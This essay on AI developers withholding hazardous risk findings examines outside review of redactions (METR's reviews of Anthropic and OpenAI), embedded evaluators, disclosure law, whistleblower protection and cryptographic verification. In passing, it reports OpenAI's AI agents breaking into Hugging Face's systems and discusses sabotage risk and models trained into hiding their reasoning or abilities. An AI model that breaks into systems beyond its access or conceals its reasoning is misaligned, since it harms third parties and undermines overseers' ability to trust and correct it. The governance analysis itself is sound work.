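In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give a reason for caution about publishing. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and is often the one who has made a mistake. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a dangerous virus. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

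Suppose five developers know the technique from the laboratory study, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. If they agreed to publish only when at least three of the five were in favour, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall to about 0.9%. It would fall less if they all relied on the same faulty assumption. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore recommend that people in this position consult one another or defer to the group.

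This argument does not justify withholding by a developer that is the only one to hold a finding. With a single holder, the chance of a mistaken publication stays at 10%, so the curse does not arise. But no one else can correct the developer's mistaken silence. Suppose the finding is a warning that ought to go out, and each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly keeping quiet. With five holders, the public stays unwarned only if all five make that mistake, which happens once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in ten for a single holder.

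Consultation can also go wrong if every holder has a veto. For the warning, the chance that at least one of the five holders wrongly blocks it is again 41%. The curse is therefore a reason to ask others before publishing a technique, but not a reason to let any one holder block a warning. A sole holder has no fellow holders to ask, but it can still ask an outsider in confidence. It has more need to, since its silence is as unilateral as the scientist's remark at the conference.

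### The case for self-judging

Letting someone other than the developer decide whether to withhold a finding also has drawbacks. The developer knows its model and its tests best. It can also act overnight, as OpenAI did with its first warning about Astra, whereas American officials could not set up a way to share the bird flu details in time. Outside judges may also leak the finding or, like some intelligence agencies, want to exploit it.

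The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that letting people judge their own cause is sometimes the least bad way to design an institution. The title opposes the old maxim that nobody should judge their own cause. He points out that constitutions often ignore this maxim, for example by letting members of the US Congress set their own pay. He values impartiality, but he thinks institutions have to trade it off against other goods, such as expertise.

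Congress sets its own pay, which is tolerable because voters can see the figure and, under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. Voters therefore have a chance to judge the politicians who made the decision. A developer that withholds a finding faces no such judgement unless an outsider learns what it withheld.

The argument from expertise also covers only part of the decision. The developer may know exactly how much its technique improves the model's answers but little about what attackers already have or what a hospital could do with a warning. The D.C. Circuit similarly thought that deciding whether to tell a patient about a risk was often not a medical judgement. But it accepted that the content of disclosure rests "in the first instance" with the doctor, who alone can identify the dangers. Knowledge and speed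 give the developer a good claim to decide first too, but they don't justify making its decision final.

OpenAI took a step towards outside review in 2023, when it said it planned to show further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. But a company that picks its advisers and may ignore them is still the judge of its own withholding. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent at the time that individual companies should not make such decisions alone and that independent third parties should play a greater role.

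Dividing the work between the developer and an outside reviewer can keep most of the developer's speed. Suppose a warning is due, and the developer decides within a day but wrongly withholds it 30% of the time, while the reviewer takes 20 days but wrongly withholds it only 10% of the time. A mistaken silence lasts 120 days, until open models catch up and the danger becomes obvious.

| Who decides | Average wait for the warning |
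|---|---|
| The developer alone | 37 days |
| The reviewer alone | 30 days |
| The developer first, then the reviewer if the developer keeps quiet | 10 days |

The numbers are invented, and they depend on the reviewer not simply repeating the developer's mistakes. They also leave out mistaken publications, which no reviewer can take back. The developer should therefore wait for the reviewer before publishing a technique that would help attackers, even if that takes the full 20 days.

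## Outside review of decisions to withhold

An outside reviewer can read the passages a developer has removed but cannot show them to anyone else. The public receives only the reviewer's verdict, which must be specific enough to be useful without describing the hazard. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has written several such verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports.

### METR's four criteria

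The first reports METR reviewed concern *sabotage risk*, the danger that an AI model acting against its developer's intentions will contribute to a catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the complete text of one report along with the version it planned to publish, and asked for public comment on the redactions. METR used four criteria:

1. *Scope*: what kind of information is missing, and how much.
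2. *Justification*: whether METR agrees with the reasons the developer gives in public.
3. *Balance*: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. *Materiality*: whether any of the missing information bears on METR's disagreements with the report.

A reviewer can answer all four questions without repeating any hazardous text. For the invented laboratory study, the reviewer might report that the developer removed two pages, that they contain the wording of a technique, as labeled, that publishing them would help novices more than it would inform the public, and that nothing in them makes the risk look larger than the public version does. Readers who trust the reviewer learn that the developer isn't hiding a worse finding, while an attacker learns almost nothing beyond what he could already tell from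 the marked gap. The reporting standard STREAM relies on the same kind of attestation.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. They were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered the company's data filtering and training methods, differences between its models, and the progress of its internal research. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that these reasons accounted for every redaction.

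Two of the missing details were material to METR's own assessment: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the computation behind Claude Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but asked it to summarise them. The final report stated that METR had received this information, so readers could see that METR's agreement rested partly on evidence they did not have.

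METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about a later model, counts five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

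Five redactions are a very small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from a large number and all five had been acceptable, up to 45% of the rest could be unacceptable (at 95% confidence). They were also not random, since they came from one company that knew METR would read them. Only one concerned public safety and so is relevant to information hazards. The review does show that a cooperative developer can still mislabel a redaction, which matters because the public has only the label to tell a hazard from a trade secret.

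METR's balance criterion also counts commercial costs in the developer's favour. If such costs cannot limit a duty to warn people of a danger, as argued earlier, a stricter reviewer would consider only whether people could learn anything about the danger from the missing passage. That reviewer would probably reach the same conclusion as METR on the four commercial redactions of March 2026, because METR thought the public would learn little from the redacted passages. The 2025 estimate of computing power is a harder case because it was both commercially sensitive and material.

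### Omissions that leave no gap

Anthropic also gave METR private information that it left out of its reports, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) does not judge this either. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on redactions for that review, although Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it had published only in summary.

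One important omission concerned a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed its model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but it privately told METR that one had never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

A reviewer who looked only at blacked-out passages would have missed this, because there were none. It is better to have the reviewer compare the public claims with the evidence behind them. For the laboratory study, the reviewer would check the 10% and the 30% against the transcripts, and also check whether removing the two missing pages was justified.

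### Who has the last word

During the March 2026 review, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's verdict. METR described this as a feature of the pilot stage and said it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which assessed the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies saw a draft a week early but had no right to approve it. Each could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions.

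A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Suppose two of ten companies would receive damaging assessments, and one of them leaves. Readers then see one damaging assessment among nine and do not know that a tenth company took part.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The investigators could publish its scope and terms in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators' private report included more than a hundred quotations from the agents' reasoning.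 OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI therefore had the final say on what to remove, and METR on whether the removals mattered. This division suits hazardous material quite well, because a statement about the whole report does not direct attackers to a particular page. But OpenAI could still have removed an important and harmless finding, though METR would then have said that something important was missing.

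Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit on what a developer could redact in *embedded assessments*, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

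The commercial category is the weak point. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. The estimate of computing power in METR's 2025 review is an example. Although an honest company would have reason to redact that estimate, a dishonest one could use the same category to hide a bad result.

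Charnock and colleagues at GovAI, a research institute, set out four options for what the public might see: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They also discuss an *exit clause*, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would let them suppress the most important findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights and a statement on whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They consider a guarantee that developers cannot block findings more important than the length of the reports.

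Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October, although Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without such control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic will not forbid publication but may ask METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance. However, Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to the company.

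| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What may the developer remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of March 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | No, but it can leave silently beforehand | Non-public information about itself |
| Investigation at OpenAI | Not of the scope and terms | Any other non-public information |
| Amodei's proposal | No | Four categories, but no finding merely for being unfavourable |
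| GovAI's recommendation | No | Narrowly defined sensitive information |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 | No | Narrow categories fixed beforehand |
| Anthropic's terms for new evaluators | Yes, by refusing approval | Whatever it makes a condition of approval |

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. It told Reuters that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

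### Public authorities as judges

All these arrangements depend on what a developer is willing to sign. American securities law instead gives the decision to a public official. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. The company may wait only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the Commission in writing.

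The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add 60 more because of a risk to national security. Any further delay requires an order from the Commission. After criminals copied records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, the Justice Department approved delays in May and June 2024, and the company disclosed the theft in July.

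The rule also requires a company to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact, but lets it leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

A similar rule for AI would require a developer to publish the conclusion of a serious risk finding within days unless a named official decided otherwise. The existing rule's three delays add up to 120 days, which would be too long for AI. Open models take about that long to catch up with the leading ones, so a maximum delay would use up all the time defenders have to prepare. The official should also have to consider the danger of withholding the finding, whereas the Attorney General has to decide only whether disclosure would be dangerous.

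Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they obey the section of the law that makes them publish a safety framework. An auditor could find that a developer had broken a promise in its framework to publish certain results. If the framework contained no such promise, a compliance audit might not cover the decision to withhold them.

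The developer also hires the auditor, and in the experiment described earlier, professional auditors judged a company's accounts more favorably when they imagined that the company had hired them. An annual audit is slow, too, because if a decision to withhold can come at any time of year, the next audit is six months away on average.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have the expertise to understand a hazardous finding, which an attorney general lacks. But their governments set them up to test models by agreement with developers, and gave them no power to order a company to publish. The American board that reviewed the bird flu papers could likewise only make recommendations. An institute that considers a redaction unjustified can complain, but the developer may then share less with it next time.

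Governments may also have their own reasons to withhold information. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, claiming that disclosure would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report.

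The daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report on the internet in 2000. It described poor maintenance and revealed nothing important about the secret equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have worried about revealing how the bomber itself worked. A judge who had read the report in 1953 could have asked the Air Force about its motive. A reviewer with public authority therefore still needs to read the withheld text, and when the government has something to lose, a reviewer from outside the government should read it too.

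### Reviewers who depend on developers

METR acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this made it slower to challenge redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In its work at OpenAI, METR was aware that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. That worry is reasonable, because the public would lose something if they stopped, but it also means that a developer can gain simply because it might refuse access.

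Financial ties between reviewers and developers are a more familiar problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to models for its experiments. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this work. GovAI's proposals include disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, and banning payments that depend on the result.

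Reviewers' dependence on developers has not prevented all criticism. While Anthropic held a veto over publication, METR wrote in its review of the section on automated research that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have drawn their own conclusions if the review had never appeared. This public notice makes a veto less dangerous than a reviewer's unannounced departure.

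Friendly pressure can still soften a review before anyone outside sees it. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report in March 2026, METR removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones. That is a good result if the revisions answered the criticisms. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, and recommends the earlier one, so readers can check whether they did.

### Reviewers who see only what the developer shows them

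Even an honest reviewer with a secure income depends on the information the developer supplies. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

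Specific questions can uncover mistakes that the developer has not noticed, but they are less useful against deliberate concealment. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but it could not directly verify the estimates of computing power.

GovAI would reverse the default, so that evaluators received any relevant information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would also talk to staff and inspect the systems, so that they could compare the documents with other evidence.

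Sampling could help as well. Suppose a developer keeps a register of 200 decisions to withhold information, and a reviewer picks 20 at random to examine in full. If 20 of the 200 were improper, the reviewer has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one was improper, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal a habit of improper withholding but likely to miss a single case, and it cannot detect a decision the developer left off the register.

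### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about findings that no register lists. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models may not prevent certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The same protection covers reports that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. Since those rules allow only "necessary" redactions, an employee could arguably report an unnecessary one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

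Protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem, but not to journalists. This suits hazardous findings well, because an employee can give the attorney general a complete transcript without exposing it to attackers. The attorney general's office may not be able to understand the transcript, so it would need specialists it can consult in confidence.

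Critics object mainly to how few people the law protects. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors, outside evaluators, and engineers in other departments who see a suppressed result. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but withholding a finding is often legal. If ten people know about an improper decision to withhold, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If only two of them are covered and the others stay silent, it falls to about 10%.

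Another criticism is that an employee must have reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger, which is hard to judge when they see only part of the developer's work. A developer could answer that a lower threshold would encourage people to hand over confidential material whenever they were overruled at work. But the recipients are officials and managers, so a mistaken report mostly wastes their time.

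Charnock and colleagues would extend protection to evaluators, so that they could report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. They concede that this may expose developers to more legal liability, and that reportable events are hard to define. They also propose a formal reporting route that would make whistleblowing less necessary. This route could bring findings too hazardous to publish to people with the power to act on them. An evaluator would take a serious concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body, which would get a largely unredacted report.

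In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to promise not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. They accepted that people should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate internal or official process where one exists. This position seems right when an employee discloses only a conclusion about a risk. But the failure of official channels would not make it any safer to publish a technique or a transcript, so in those cases the employee should disclose that the developer ignored a warning and leave out the hazardous details.

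### Presumptions, expiry dates and appeals

Rules can also make a reviewer's job easier by settling in advance what happens in unclear cases. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information contains several rules of this kind. Officials may not classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret. When they classify something, they must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think is wrong, and an appeals panel drawn from several agencies can overrule the agency that classified the information.

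The rules did not end excessive secrecy. In 2022 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that deficiencies in the classification system were undermining national security as well as democratic aims. Excessive secrecy probably persists because officials can lose their careers for a leak but are seldom punished for classifying too much. A developer's staff have similar incentives. A presumption of disclosure will not change their behaviour unless somebody checks the doubtful cases and publishes how often the developer was wrong.

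Expiry dates need less enforcement, because secrecy ends unless somebody acts to extend it. They suit conclusions and embarrassing figures. For a technique that still works on open models, the date should trigger a new decision rather than automatic release, like the review dates discussed earlier. The reviewer, not the developer, should make that decision, and the public should be told about any extension.

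It is hard to challenge a redaction without knowing what it hides. British courts partly address this in some national security cases by having a *special advocate* with security clearance read the secret evidence and argue for the person who may not see it. After reading it, the advocate normally cannot take instructions from that person without permission, and so can easily miss a point that only that person would notice. At present, only the developer has someone to argue its case. An advocate for the public would have the same difficulty with the laboratory transcripts but could still argue that the developer had removed too much.

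### Proofs that reveal nothing else

In some cases, technical methods could verify part of what outsiders would otherwise have to take on the reviewer's word. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that a model with secret internal settings achieved a certain score on a public test. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside. A developer could load its model into an enclave, a government could load its secret questions, and the enclave would release only the score.

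Researchers have demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs on real but comparatively small models. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues proved the test results of several kinds of neural network while keeping the networks' settings secret. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used such proofs to audit image classifiers and recommendation systems without revealing the models or their training data. Charnock and colleagues, in their earlier paper on outside evaluators' access, say that these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can use them reliably at scale, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

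A simpler method already works for redacted documents. The developer divides its complete report into passages, adds a long random string to each, and hashes each passage together with its string. It then hashes the whole list of hashes and publishes this final hash. The public version contains the visible passages with their random strings, and only a hash in place of each removed passage. Anyone can rebuild the list of hashes and check it against the published final hash. A reviewer with the complete report can do the same, so the public knows that the reviewer read the same report and that the developer changed nothing except the marked gaps.

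This would not show whether the removed passages should have been removed, or whether the complete report was honest. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof can confirm a score without showing that the test was any good. Neither method could establish that novices in the laboratory study succeeded 30% of the time with the model, because the novices worked by hand at a bench. To check that result, somebody has to read the transcripts and ask the people who scored them.
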